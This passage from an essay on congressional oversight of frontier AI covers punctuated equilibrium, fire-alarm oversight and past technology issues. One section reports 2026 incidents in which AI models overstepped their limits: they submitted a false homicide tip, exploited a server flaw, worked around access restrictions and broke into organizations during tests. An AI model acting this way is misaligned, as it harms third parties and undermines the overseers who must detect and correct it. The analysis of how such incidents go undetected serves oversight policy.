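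*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen 2003) uses this history to show how American policy changes. The same history also bears on the third premise of the pessimistic argument, that competent oversight takes years of informed attention. After 1950 Social Security no longer needed Congress's enthusiasm to keep going. If one burst of lawmaking can set up something that then runs by itself, it may not matter much that interest in frontier AI will fade.

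### Policy monopolies and how they break

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed a term from evolutionary biology, punctuated equilibrium, for the finding that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes in large bursts. Baumgartner and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the stability often comes from a policy monopoly, a small set of institutions that controls decisions on a subject. A monopoly depends on a simple, favorable idea of what the policy is for, which they call its image. As long as most people accept the image, outsiders have little reason to get involved, and insiders answer complaints with small adjustments. This is negative feedback, in which a push away from the usual state sets off a correction, as with a thermostat.

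Sometimes an issue's image changes, as it did when people came to associate nuclear power with danger instead of progress. Politicians who had stayed out decide the issue concerns them, and critics look for a new venue (another body with authority over the issue, such as a different committee, a court or a state legislature). Overlapping jurisdictions usually slow change, but now they speed it up because people who lose in one venue can try the next. Each newcomer attracts others, and while this positive feedback lasts, a modest event can have large consequences.

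Federal crime policy went through such a period in the late 1960s. The federal government had previously played a fairly small part in fighting crime. Then press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures of attention stopped moving together, and specialists took over crime policy again.

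Baumgartner and Jones, like Downs, argue that institutions created in a burst often outlast it and so establish a new equilibrium. The crime law is a mixed example. The agency it created to distribute grants, the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, closed in 1982, but other offices in the Justice Department took over much of its work.

Congress has not yet given frontier AI to any one agency or committee, so a burst of legislation would have no monopoly in federal law to break. It would create the first settled arrangement. That arrangement might last but still be poor if it consisted of a few officials, committee members and companies who dealt comfortably with one another while nobody else was watching.

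### How friction turns steady pressure into sudden change

Institutional friction means the costs, such as votes, vetoes and floor time, that must be overcome before attention becomes law. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen start from an imaginary government with no such costs, whose response R to a signal S is simply

R = bS

where b is the benefit of acting on the signal. Adding a fixed cost C gives

R = bS − C

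and nothing happens at all while bS is smaller than C. Taken literally, the equation predicts a tiny response once the signal barely exceeds the cost. The large response comes from a further assumption, which Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, explain by comparing politics to an earthquake. Friction holds the earth's plates in place while pressure builds, and when they finally slip they release much more than the latest small push.

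The invented numbers below show the effect. Each year adds new pressure for action to whatever is left from earlier years. When the total reaches an institution's threshold, the institution responds to all of it and the total goes back to zero. The threshold is 4 for hearings and 10 for laws.

| Year | New pressure | Response without friction | Hearings (threshold 4) | Laws (threshold 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
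| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The law passes in year 6, although the new pressure that year is the same as in year 1, when nothing happened. The biggest shock, in year 3, leads only to hearings.

Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues expect the threshold to be higher during a war or an economic crisis and lower when Congress is already dealing with a related issue, as happened with anything connected to terrorism after 2001. Pressure can also fade, which the equations leave out. If people forget half of the accumulated pressure each year, the total in this example never rises above 4 and the law never passes. Friction and the issue-attention cycle therefore hinder legislation more together than either does alone. Anyone hoping for a burst on AI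 has to assume that new incidents will arrive faster than people forget the old ones, or that one will be very large.

### Evidence from hearings, laws and budgets

Baumgartner and Jones's team measured how much 60 categories of federal spending changed from year to year between 1947 and 2003. Most changes were very small. Moderate changes were rarer than a bell curve would predict, and very large ones were much more common, a pattern statisticians call fat-tailed. If governments adjusted spending in proportion to changes in the world, yearly changes across many programs should roughly form a bell curve, because adding many independent causes together tends to produce one.

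L-kurtosis measures how strongly a set of changes has this shape. It is a ratio whose numerator is a quarter of the average of (x₄ − x₁) − 3(x₃ − x₂) over all possible draws of four values, sorted from smallest, x₁, to largest, x₄. The denominator is half the average gap between two values drawn at random. Evenly spread values score 0, a bell curve scores about 0.123, and the maximum is 1. Researchers prefer L-kurtosis to ordinary kurtosis, for which a bell curve scores 3, because a single extreme value can distort the ordinary measure.

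Jones, Sulkin and Larsen proposed that change becomes more abrupt as an issue moves from hearings to laws to budgets, because each step is harder. The table gives their figures alongside the L-kurtosis that Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues calculated from slightly longer records. The last column shows how quickly large increases become rare, and a value closer to zero means large increases are more common.

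| Yearly changes in | Kurtosis (2003) | L-kurtosis (2009) | Slope for increases (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House hearings | 29.3 | 0.33 | −0.575 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 | 0.27 | −0.647 |
| Laws | 23.8 | 0.25 | −0.448 |
| Budget authority, by category | 85.3 | 0.48 | not comparable |

Budgets clearly change more abruptly than laws or hearings. The evidence that laws change more abruptly than hearings is much weaker, because it comes only from the slopes, and both kinds of kurtosis are slightly lower for laws than for hearings. In the 2009 figures, laws have the same L-kurtosis as county results in presidential elections, where friction should be low.

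One reason may be that the researchers counted laws without weighting them by importance. The Social Security law of 1950 counts once, and so does the 1946 adjustment that added some veterans' survivors. A count can show that Congress passed more laws on a subject, but it can't distinguish a minor fix from a transformation, and the theory is about that difference. The budget figures do measure size, in dollars.

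Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found similar budget patterns in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary, and concluded that the changes follow a power law, a particular mathematical curve. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, later warned that the usual graphical test for that curve can mislead. The fat tails also show up in the kurtosis figures, so they do not depend on that test.

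The cause of these bursts is less certain. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen point out that bandwagons and fads also produce fat tails, and their method cannot distinguish those effects from friction. The difference matters for AI. A burst caused by friction releases years of accumulated demand, and some of the proposals may have had years of work behind them, whereas a bandwagon can start with very little of either.

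In the same research, budget increases were more abrupt than cuts in most of the countries studied, which favors the objection to the third premise. Governments tend to enter a new field quickly and leave it slowly because of sunk costs, long commitments and the habits of agencies. But a budget category usually has recipients who will protest if they lose the money. A body that tests AI models would have few such defenders, because it would cost little and mainly benefit the public at large.

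Friction also affects how closely Congress follows public concerns. Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson (2009), in *Representation and American Governing Institutions*, compared the problems that Gallup's respondents called most important with the subjects of hearings, bills, laws, executive orders and other official activity. The harder it was to act through a channel, the weaker the match. A committee chair can respond to a worried public by scheduling a hearing for the next month, but by the time a law passes, the public may be worried about something else. They compared only subjects, so a close match does not mean Congress did what people wanted.

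### Why a proposal has to be ready

John Kingdon gave another explanation of sudden change in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy. He described three streams that run through Washington largely independently:

- **Problems:** conditions that officials have come to think they should do something about, often because of a disaster, a report or a change in a statistic.
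- **Policies:** proposals that specialists draft, criticize and revise, whether or not anyone in power is interested.
- **Politics:** elections, the public mood, pressure from organized groups and changes of personnel.

A policy window opens when a problem, a ready proposal and favorable politics coincide. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend years promoting a proposal and try to connect it to whatever problem is getting attention. Some windows open on a schedule, such as when a law expires, but most open with little warning and close within months.

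Drafting takes longer than that. Someone has to choose an agency, define which companies the rules cover, estimate the cost and find out which committee chairs will object. By 1950, the commission reports and a decade of bills had settled much of this for Social Security. Oil-spill bills had also been before Congress long before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. If nothing suitable is ready, members use what they have, such as a bill designed for a different problem. The quiet years therefore matter more in Kingdon's account than in the friction model. For AI, the question is how much usable bill text existed when each window opened between 2016 and 2026.

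### What happens to a reform after enactment

A law may not last after it passes. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several celebrated reforms through the years after enactment. Most of them took advantages away from organized groups to benefit the general public, which had less reason to keep watching. Oversight of frontier AI would similarly impose costs on a few rich companies and spread the benefits over everyone.

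Airline deregulation survived. Before 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress phased out those powers and closed the board at the end of 1984, so airlines no longer had an agency to lobby for protection. Airlines spent heavily on hub airports, new low-fare companies entered the market, and several famous carriers went bankrupt. Within a decade the industry had been rebuilt around open competition. Passengers kept complaining, but Congress did not bring the old system back.

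The Tax Reform Act of 1986 did worse. Congress cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28% and paid for it by removing many tax breaks. But the tax committees kept their power to grant new ones, and lobbyists kept asking for them. Ordinary taxpayers each gained a little and had no organization to defend the bargain. By 1993 the top rate was 39.6%, and Congress has added many tax breaks since, though some of the 1986 limits on tax shelters remain in force.

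Farm subsidies returned even sooner. In 1996 Congress ended payments that rose when crop prices fell and replaced them with fixed payments scheduled to decline over seven years. When prices dropped in 1998, the farm groups and agriculture committees were still in place, and Congress approved emergency aid year after year. In 2002 it restored subsidies tied to prices.

Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it breaks up the institutions that sustained the old policy and gives powerful people reasons to defend the new one. Private investment gives them an especially strong reason. The market in sulfur dioxide permits that Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain gained defenders because power companies had bought permits and planned around them. Even so, the permits lost almost all their value after a federal court ruled against a related regulation in 2008 and the Environmental Protection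 Agency turned to limits set state by state.

His cases support the objection to the third premise only in part. Airline deregulation needed little further attention because Congress was abolishing a regulator, and a closed agency needs no funding or staff. Oversight of AI would require Congress to create an agency and keep it capable. The farm and tax laws also failed because attention faded unevenly, which the friction model leaves out. Most members had moved on, but the few who still cared sat on the committees that could change the law, and they cared on behalf of the groups that had lost.

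To outlast the burst of attention that produced it, an AI law would have to give influential groups a reason to protect it. Companies that have paid for testing and security might prefer to keep rules that also bind their competitors. Insurers, auditors and large customers might come to rely on the test results. These groups form only if the law takes effect quickly enough for them to spend money on it, so a law that began with years of study would give them nothing to defend. A committee would also need clear jurisdiction over AI, so that its chair benefited from keeping the agency in good order, and the agency would need funding that continued after Congress's attention faded.

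If friction makes Congress act on a subject in bursts, the people who write the first law should assume that the second may be ten years away. Social Security could go eleven years without a major law, from 1939 to 1950, because old-age pensions changed little in that time. AI models will keep changing while any technical threshold in the statute stays fixed. The law would therefore have to let the agency revise definitions and tests on its own, and require companies to report to it without a new request from Congress.

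## What competent oversight requires

Social Security could run for years on the 1950 law partly because its failures were easy to see. Retirees knew when a check did not arrive, and could write to a member of Congress whose staff understood the complaint. Competent oversight does not seem to take years of informed attention when the public can do this much of the monitoring. The case for that attention is stronger with frontier AI, because few people outside the companies can see what a model has done.

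### The case for fire alarms

By the early 1980s many political scientists thought that Congress neglected oversight, since it spent little time on routine reviews of agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) argued that members had sensibly chosen a method that took less time and effort. It assumed that members want credit from potential supporters, and routine reviews, which it called "police patrols", earn little of it. Staff read documents, commission studies and prepare hearings, mostly about decisions that nobody minds. They can examine only a sample, so they also miss some decisions that do upset voters.

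In fire-alarm oversight, Congress instead gives people procedures to use, such as a right to see an agency's records, comment on a proposed rule or sue. Those people then look for problems and spend most of the time and money this takes. Members hear mainly about decisions that bother someone, and they get credit for fixing them. When a statute is vague, complaints also show members which uses of the agency's discretion their supporters object to.

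If fire-alarm oversight works for AI, Congress needs one law that sets up the alarms and enough time to answer them, rather than years of attention. But an alarm works only if somebody can see the harm and has a legal right to complain or get information, and if someone in Congress understands the complaint and wants to act on it. The 2014 scandal over veterans' hospitals met all these conditions. Patients knew they were waiting, an inspector general could demand the records, and the veterans' committees had dealt with the hospitals for decades.

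Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars know far more about the procedures than about the last condition, whether individual legislators step in once an alarm has sounded. They argue that lobbyists help friendly members step in by supplying information and labor. A complaint from people without lobbyists is therefore less likely to lead a legislator to act, even if it has merit.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to complain, hardly works when they can't see what is happening. *Police Patrols vs. Fire Alarms* (2004), a conference paper based on the archived papers of deceased legislators, found that Congress never systematically supervised the Central Intelligence Agency under Presidents Truman and Eisenhower. Voters could not complain about operations they had never heard of. The public knows about as little of AI companies' internal tests, though these are not state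 secrets.

### The growth of active oversight

The political scientist Joel Aberbach doubted that Congress relied on alarms as much as this theory implied. For *Keeping a Watchful Eye* he counted the days committees spent on hearings and meetings held mainly for oversight. There were 146 in the first half of 1961, about 8% of the total, and 587 in the first half of 1983, about 25%. He also interviewed senior committee staff, who kept up networks of contacts inside the agencies and often knew about a problem before anyone complained. According to MacDonald (2023), Aberbach's explanation was that committees had acquired large professional staffs with long experience of the agencies they watched.

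The increase lasted into the 1990s only as a share of committee meetings. Committees were meeting less often by then and holding fewer oversight sessions, but almost a third of their meetings were for oversight, according to the Wilson Center's *Overseeing Oversight*. Aberbach took this as a sign that Congress was still vigilant. Jonathan Lewallen's *Committees and the Decline of Lawmaking in Congress* (2020) instead argues that committees put their time into oversight because party leaders had taken control of the legislative agenda, and committees could no longer count on getting a bill to the floor. Lewallen finds that partisanship alone does not explain the change. If he is right, a committee may question AI companies at length because it has little hope of passing a law about them.

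Hearing days don't show who found the problem either. If a committee responds to a newspaper story with six days of hearings, a count like Aberbach's rises by six, although the newspaper found the problem. The count also leaves out oversight done without hearings. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) describes an investigation in which committee staff read posts and emails, used reports from an inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, and published written findings without holding a hearing. Much of the useful oversight of AI would probably be done this way.

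### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips, indicating that the sender might have information about a homicide. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

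Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to notify the police by phone or email.

Two days later Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It had notified the agencies and briefed the White House, and it withheld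 the names of the organizations, partly at their request. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the White House then directed AI firms to secure their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) adds that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

If Anthropic had kept quiet, probably nobody else would have raised the alarm. The police had the tip in their records, but only as spam, and a detective who read it would have suspected a crank before suspecting an AI model. The victim's family never saw the tip. An employee could have gone to the press or to Congress, but only after the company found out on 28 September.

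The tip did no damage, but the summer's disclosures showed that more serious incidents can also go unnoticed. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. That prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that its models had broken into three organizations during cybersecurity tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* (2026). The earliest intrusion dated from April, PBS reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Two of the three victims had not detected anything before Anthropic contacted them, according to CyberScoop.

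*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what its models did, but missed a set that included a fourth intrusion, from January. Staff found that set in August only because they were assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found nothing else as serious. METR helped uncover an intrusion by asking to see the files, but its review depended on an agreement with Anthropic and could continue past eight weeks only if both sides consented.

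One government body did find an incident through its own testing, but it was British. The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, and reported on 4 August that the model had acted outside the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its usual practice then but no longer is. The institute therefore helped cause the harm it discovered, and it knew about that harm firsthand because the logs were its own.

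### Which tools fit which model

The table groups the usual proposals for AI by the model of oversight they serve and gives an estimate of what each would have done about the Philadelphia tip. Several of the proposals appear in current bills.

| Tool | Model of oversight | Likely effect on the Philadelphia case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents to the government | Fire alarm, sounded by the company | Could have shortened the nine days after discovery, with no effect on the 72 before it |
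| Duty to notify whoever the incident affected | Fire alarm, sounded by the victim | The same, but the police could have complained in public sooner |
| Whistleblower protection | Fire alarm, sounded by an employee | None until an employee knew |
| Outside audit of the company's logs and monitoring | Police patrol | Could have found the tip earlier, or found that the company was not looking |
| Government testing of models before release | Police patrol | Might have revealed a tendency to submit real forms |

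Incident reporting is the easiest of these to get through Congress, because it costs companies little and sounds reasonable to nearly everyone. But it depends on companies looking for incidents. A firm that searches 481 million transcripts will have more to report, and will get worse headlines, than a firm that searches none. Without audits, a reporting requirement could reward firms for not looking.

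Whistleblower protection addresses a different failure, in which people at a company know about a danger and managers decide to hide it. Employees who fear losing their jobs and shares have good reason to keep quiet, and legal protection weakens that reason a little. But they also need someone to tell who can understand the evidence. If a safety researcher brings a committee forty pages on a model's behavior in testing, a staff member must be able to tell whether the document reflects a hazard, a known quirk or a personal grudge.

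### Expertise inside Congress

Congress built most of its expertise in the 1970s and cut much of it in the 1990s. The table gives approximate staff numbers based on the Brookings Institution's *Vital Statistics on Congress*.

| Body | 1993 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| House committees | 2,100 | 1,200 |
| Government Accountability Office | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Congressional Research Service | 800 | 600 |
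| Office of Technology Assessment | 140 | 0 |

The sharpest fall in committee staff came in 1995, when a new Republican majority in the House cut their number by a third. Committees usually hold more oversight hearings when the president belongs to the other party, but according to Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight*, that effect disappears in committees with few staff. Democratic chairs will have strong partisan reasons to investigate the administration's handling of AI in 2027, but whether they get beyond a few hostile hearings may depend on the staff they can hire.

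Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of advice on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The office produced roughly 750 reports, on subjects from missile defense to genetic testing, and its budget near the end was about $22 million a year. For a large study, staff would convene a panel of outside experts and interested groups, send drafts to many reviewers, and set out Congress's options and their likely consequences without recommending any option. The office's 1985 report on information technology research included a chapter on artificial intelligence.

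The Office of Technology Assessment closed in September 1995. The new majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, some Republicans still resented the office's skeptical reports on President Reagan's missile defense plans, and critics complained that its studies took a year or two and often arrived after the vote. Few people outside Washington had any stake in it. Congress stopped funding the office but did not repeal the 1972 law that created it, so it still exists in statute without staff. In 2019 the House passed $6 million to restart it, but the Senate did not agree.

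The office's reports would not have settled whether a particular model was dangerous, since it had no laboratory to test one and no power over companies. They did give members of both parties a common account of the facts, written by people who worked for Congress. The office also trained staff who understood both a technical field and how Congress worked, an unusual combination.

The Government Accountability Office has taken over part of this work. In 2019 it set up a team for science and technology assessment, which soon had more than 100 people. It has published a framework for judging whether agencies use AI responsibly, along with assessments of how companies train generative AI and of its effects on people and the environment. It is strongest at auditing federal agencies, and can examine the Commerce Department's AI work much more easily than OpenAI's. It reported in a 2024 assessment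 that developers do not publish full details of their training data. The Congressional Research Service, which relies mainly on published material, writes briefings on AI policy, compares bills and answers members' questions, usually within days or weeks. Neither agency runs its own tests of frontier models, so on the most technical questions Congress depends on the companies and on whatever the executive branch chooses to share.

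Hearings partly make up for a lack of expert staff. Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You's *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023) uses records of 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. It finds that some kinds of witness offer more analysis than others, and that committees' partisan interests influence how much they turn to outsiders and which ones they invite. Hearings are still a poor substitute for staff who already know the subject, because someone has to choose the witnesses and notice when one dodges a question. Choosing witnesses is harder than usual for frontier AI, because the people with the best information work for the companies, and many independent experts used to work for them or get research funding or model access from them.

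More staff alone would not be enough. Lewallen's argument implies that even a well-staffed committee will shift toward oversight if leaders keep its bills off the floor. That shift harms a committee less if it already has a good statute to supervise than if it is still trying to pass one.

### Leaving the expertise to an agency

An obvious objection is that Congress does not need to understand frontier AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviews clinical trials, and Congress supervises the agency without knowing much pharmacology. An AI agency could likewise hire engineers, inspect logs and test models, while Congress sets the budget and the broad rules.

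The standard worry is that experts will mislead the people they work for. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, argue that a legislator who knows little can still learn from an expert if somebody can check the claim, if lying carries a penalty, or if making the claim requires the speaker to give something up. Congress can create some of these conditions by requiring sworn statements from companies, giving the Government Accountability Office access to the agency's files, and protecting agency employees who contradict their superiors.

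Members would still need to know enough to ask whether the agency is finding problems itself or only hearing about them from others. A good measure, and one anyone can follow, would be the share of incidents that its own inspectors discovered. Members should also know whether companies have refused the agency access, how many of its technical posts are vacant, how often its evaluators leave for the firms they evaluated, and whether its definition of a frontier model still covers the strongest ones. None of this requires understanding how a model works, but somebody has to ask every year and remember last year's answers. Half a dozen experienced staff could probably manage it.

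Relying on complaints, known as fire-alarm oversight, will not work for this, because most complaints about an AI agency would come from companies that want it to do less. Companies will notice at once if the agency is too strict, and their lobbyists will call Congress. But if it is too lax, the result may be a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has seen, so nobody will complain. Lax drug regulation can also go unnoticed at first, but patients, doctors and plaintiffs' lawyers eventually see the injuries.

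The agency also has to believe that the committee might act. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* models hearings as a signal of how likely a committee is to draft and pass a bill overruling an agency. The signal is weaker if everyone knows the committee can't get a bill to the floor. Evidence on what hearings achieve is limited. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight has a significant effect on agencies, although he thinks Congress is poorly designed to provide it. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, in the *American Political Science Review*, says that scholars know almost nothing about how well oversight constrains agencies, mainly because most agencies' output has no market price and is hard to evaluate.

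The third premise is therefore true of the specialists but mostly false of Congress as a whole. Someone has to watch frontier AI closely for years, but an agency, an auditor and a few committee staff can do that while most members think about other things. This is hard because the agency would first have to be set up. The Office of Technology Assessment began work about fifteen months after its law was signed, and it had no companies to inspect or lawsuits to fight. An AI agency that Congress created at the end of 2027 and that moved just as fast would open in early 2029, under a new president and a new Congress, and some of the members who wrote its law would already have left.

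## Technology issues that left the agenda

In 1977 committees of the House and Senate held at least 19 days of hearings on recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms, but in 1978 they held only one. No one had been hurt by the technique, and Congress never passed a law to regulate it. This history fits the second premise of the pessimistic argument, that attention usually falls after an early peak. Nanotechnology, online privacy and self-driving cars have since followed parts of the same course, though for different reasons. None of the four subjects has its own code in the Policy Agendas Project, so the counts below come from committee records and lists of bills.

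### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from two organisms and put the result into bacteria. Many used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some feared that a harmless strain might acquire a gene that made it dangerous. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences recommended postponing certain experiments. In February 1975, 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that riskier experiments should require stricter containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976 (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). The guidelines bound only researchers who received federal money.

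Concern persisted after NIH issued the guidelines. Critics thought the agency had given the public too little say, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held contentious hearings on experiments at the city's universities. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi 2017) recounts that Senator Edward Kennedy had already complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private. The Senate passed his bill for a study commission in May 1976, but the House never passed it.

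The hearings that Johnson lists show how sharp the peak was.

| Year | Days of hearings on recombinant DNA |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 1 |
| 1976 | 1 |
| 1977 | 19 |
| 1978 | 1 |
| 1979 | 0 |
| 1980 | 1 |
| 1981 | 2 |

One House science subcommittee held 12 of the 19 hearing days in 1977. Spivak and colleagues' table counts 16 bills and resolutions introduced in 1977 and 1978. Democrats sponsored all of them, and some were near copies of one another. The mildest would have set up a commission to study the subject. Others would have licensed laboratories, with fines for violations that ran from $1,000 in one bill to $50,000 in another. Kennedy's S. 1217 got through committee in July 1977, and two House committees approved H.R. 11192 in the spring of 1978, but neither bill reached the floor.

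The main reason seems to have been that the scientists changed their minds. While the bills were still advancing, the journalist Walter Sullivan noted the irony that several of those who had first raised the alarm now believed the work was safe and were lobbying against the strictest provisions. Specialists in infectious disease had largely agreed that adding a foreign gene would not turn K-12, the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into a pathogen. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, regretted having supported a moratorium and campaigned against any legislation.

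Members were also divided. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, some wanted strong penalties, some trusted scientists to regulate themselves, and some wanted to leave the matter to cities and states. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to a statute because he could revise them as the evidence came in. NIH loosened the rules in December 1978 and twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12, the strain that about 80% of the studies used.

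Congress kept some interest in the technology. Thirty representatives had asked for a study of it in 1976, which led to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* in 1981, three years after the last serious bill. In 1980 a senator proposed that companies only notify the government of their work with the technique, and Congress took no action on that either.

NIH's advisory committee therefore remained the main overseer. In 1982 it voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions that received NIH money, after some of the scientists behind Asilomar proposed a voluntary code. But as *Regulation of Biotechnology Products* notes, the committee never had authority over most commercial firms. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

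### Whether Congress was right to lose interest

The case that Congress read the evidence correctly is strong. The National Library of Medicine reports that in three decades of recombinant DNA research, no experiment accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen. By 1978 researchers had used the technique to make human insulin. If Congress had written the 1976 containment rules into law, it would have had to amend the law each time new results made a rule unnecessary, and NIH revised its rules much faster than Congress usually legislates.

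Even the guidelines were hard to change at first, because NIH had not included a procedure for revising them. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, says in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this omission did more harm than the strictness of the original rules. Yet he puts the total delay to research at two or three years at most, and calls the early caution prudent because nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger.

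The opposing argument is that Congress got a good result by luck. Most of the people who judged the danger to be small wanted to do the experiments. NIH both funded the research and policed it, which the biochemist Erwin Chargaff called an irreconcilable conflict of interest. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that critics at the 1976 hearing on the draft guidelines also objected that the guidelines would not cover research without government funding. NIH issued the guidelines largely as the scientists had recommended.

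NIH relied on federal grants to enforce its rules on recombinant DNA research. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorization. NIH imposed penalties that affected his existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years. It could not have penalized a company scientist without grants in this way.

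As far as laboratory danger was concerned, Congress was probably right to drop the strict bills, though it was following the scientists' judgment more than its own. Its failure to do anything about private research is harder to defend. The 1980 bill would have required only notice from companies, and neither the safety record nor the need for flexible rules was much of an argument against that. Fading attention did little damage because an expert committee was already at work before the hearings peaked. It met in public, kept meeting after members of Congress had moved on, and later reviewed the first proposals for human gene therapy. If the experiments had turned out to be dangerous, the committee could have said so, but Congress would have had to start again on the firms the committee didn't cover.

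### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in 2000 that self-replicating machines might one day run out of control, and toxicologists asked what tiny particles would do to people's lungs. But most members of Congress saw nanotechnology as an opportunity for American industry. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 set up a federal research program and dealt with the dangers mainly by ordering studies, including one that was to consider self-replicating machines.

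That act was the high point. It authorized money for agencies only through the fiscal year 2008, and the attempts to renew it went as follows:

- In 2008 the House passed a renewal by 407 votes to 6. The Senate did not act on its own version.
- In February 2009 the House passed essentially the same bill by voice vote. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and stayed there.
- In 2010 the House science committee put the text into a larger science bill, but the nanotechnology title came out before that bill became law.
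- In 2011 and 2012 nobody introduced a comprehensive renewal.
- A new attempt in the Congress of 2013 and 2014 failed, and so did one that members introduced in 2015.

The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013) records the votes, and a later edition covers the attempts after 2010. AIP's *House Passes Nano Bill* (2009) confirms that the 2009 bill had the same text as the one that stalled the year before.

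Only six House members opposed the bill to renew the nanotechnology program, and it failed because hardly anyone needed it, not because of deep disagreement. Many provisions of the 2003 act have no end date, and agencies could keep spending on nanotechnology as long as Congress appropriated the money. There was no disaster and the self-replicating machines never appeared, so senators had no reason to give the bill limited floor time. The renewal bills would have improved the program's planning and its work on safety, so their failure did some harm, though it was modest.

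The limited oversight of nanotechnology comes mostly from laws older than the 2003 nanotechnology act. The Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs that contain nanoparticles as it reviews other drugs. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency used its authority over chemicals to make companies report once on certain nanoscale materials.

### Social media and data privacy

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified for about ten hours over two days that April, first to a joint hearing of two Senate committees and then to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Members of both parties said the country needed a privacy law, but Congress has still not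 passed a general one.

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act was the closest Congress has come to passing a comprehensive federal privacy law (Kerry 2026, *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*). The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 on 20 July 2022. Speaker Nancy Pelosi never brought it to the floor because leaders in her home state of California objected that it would displace parts of their own privacy law.

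A second bipartisan bill was introduced in 2024 and passed a subcommittee in May. To win over Republicans, the full committee's chair dropped a civil rights provision, but lost the support of Democrats and many advocacy groups as a result. Senator Ted Cruz opposed letting individuals sue, and word spread that House leaders would not take up the bill. The vote planned for 27 June did not take place.

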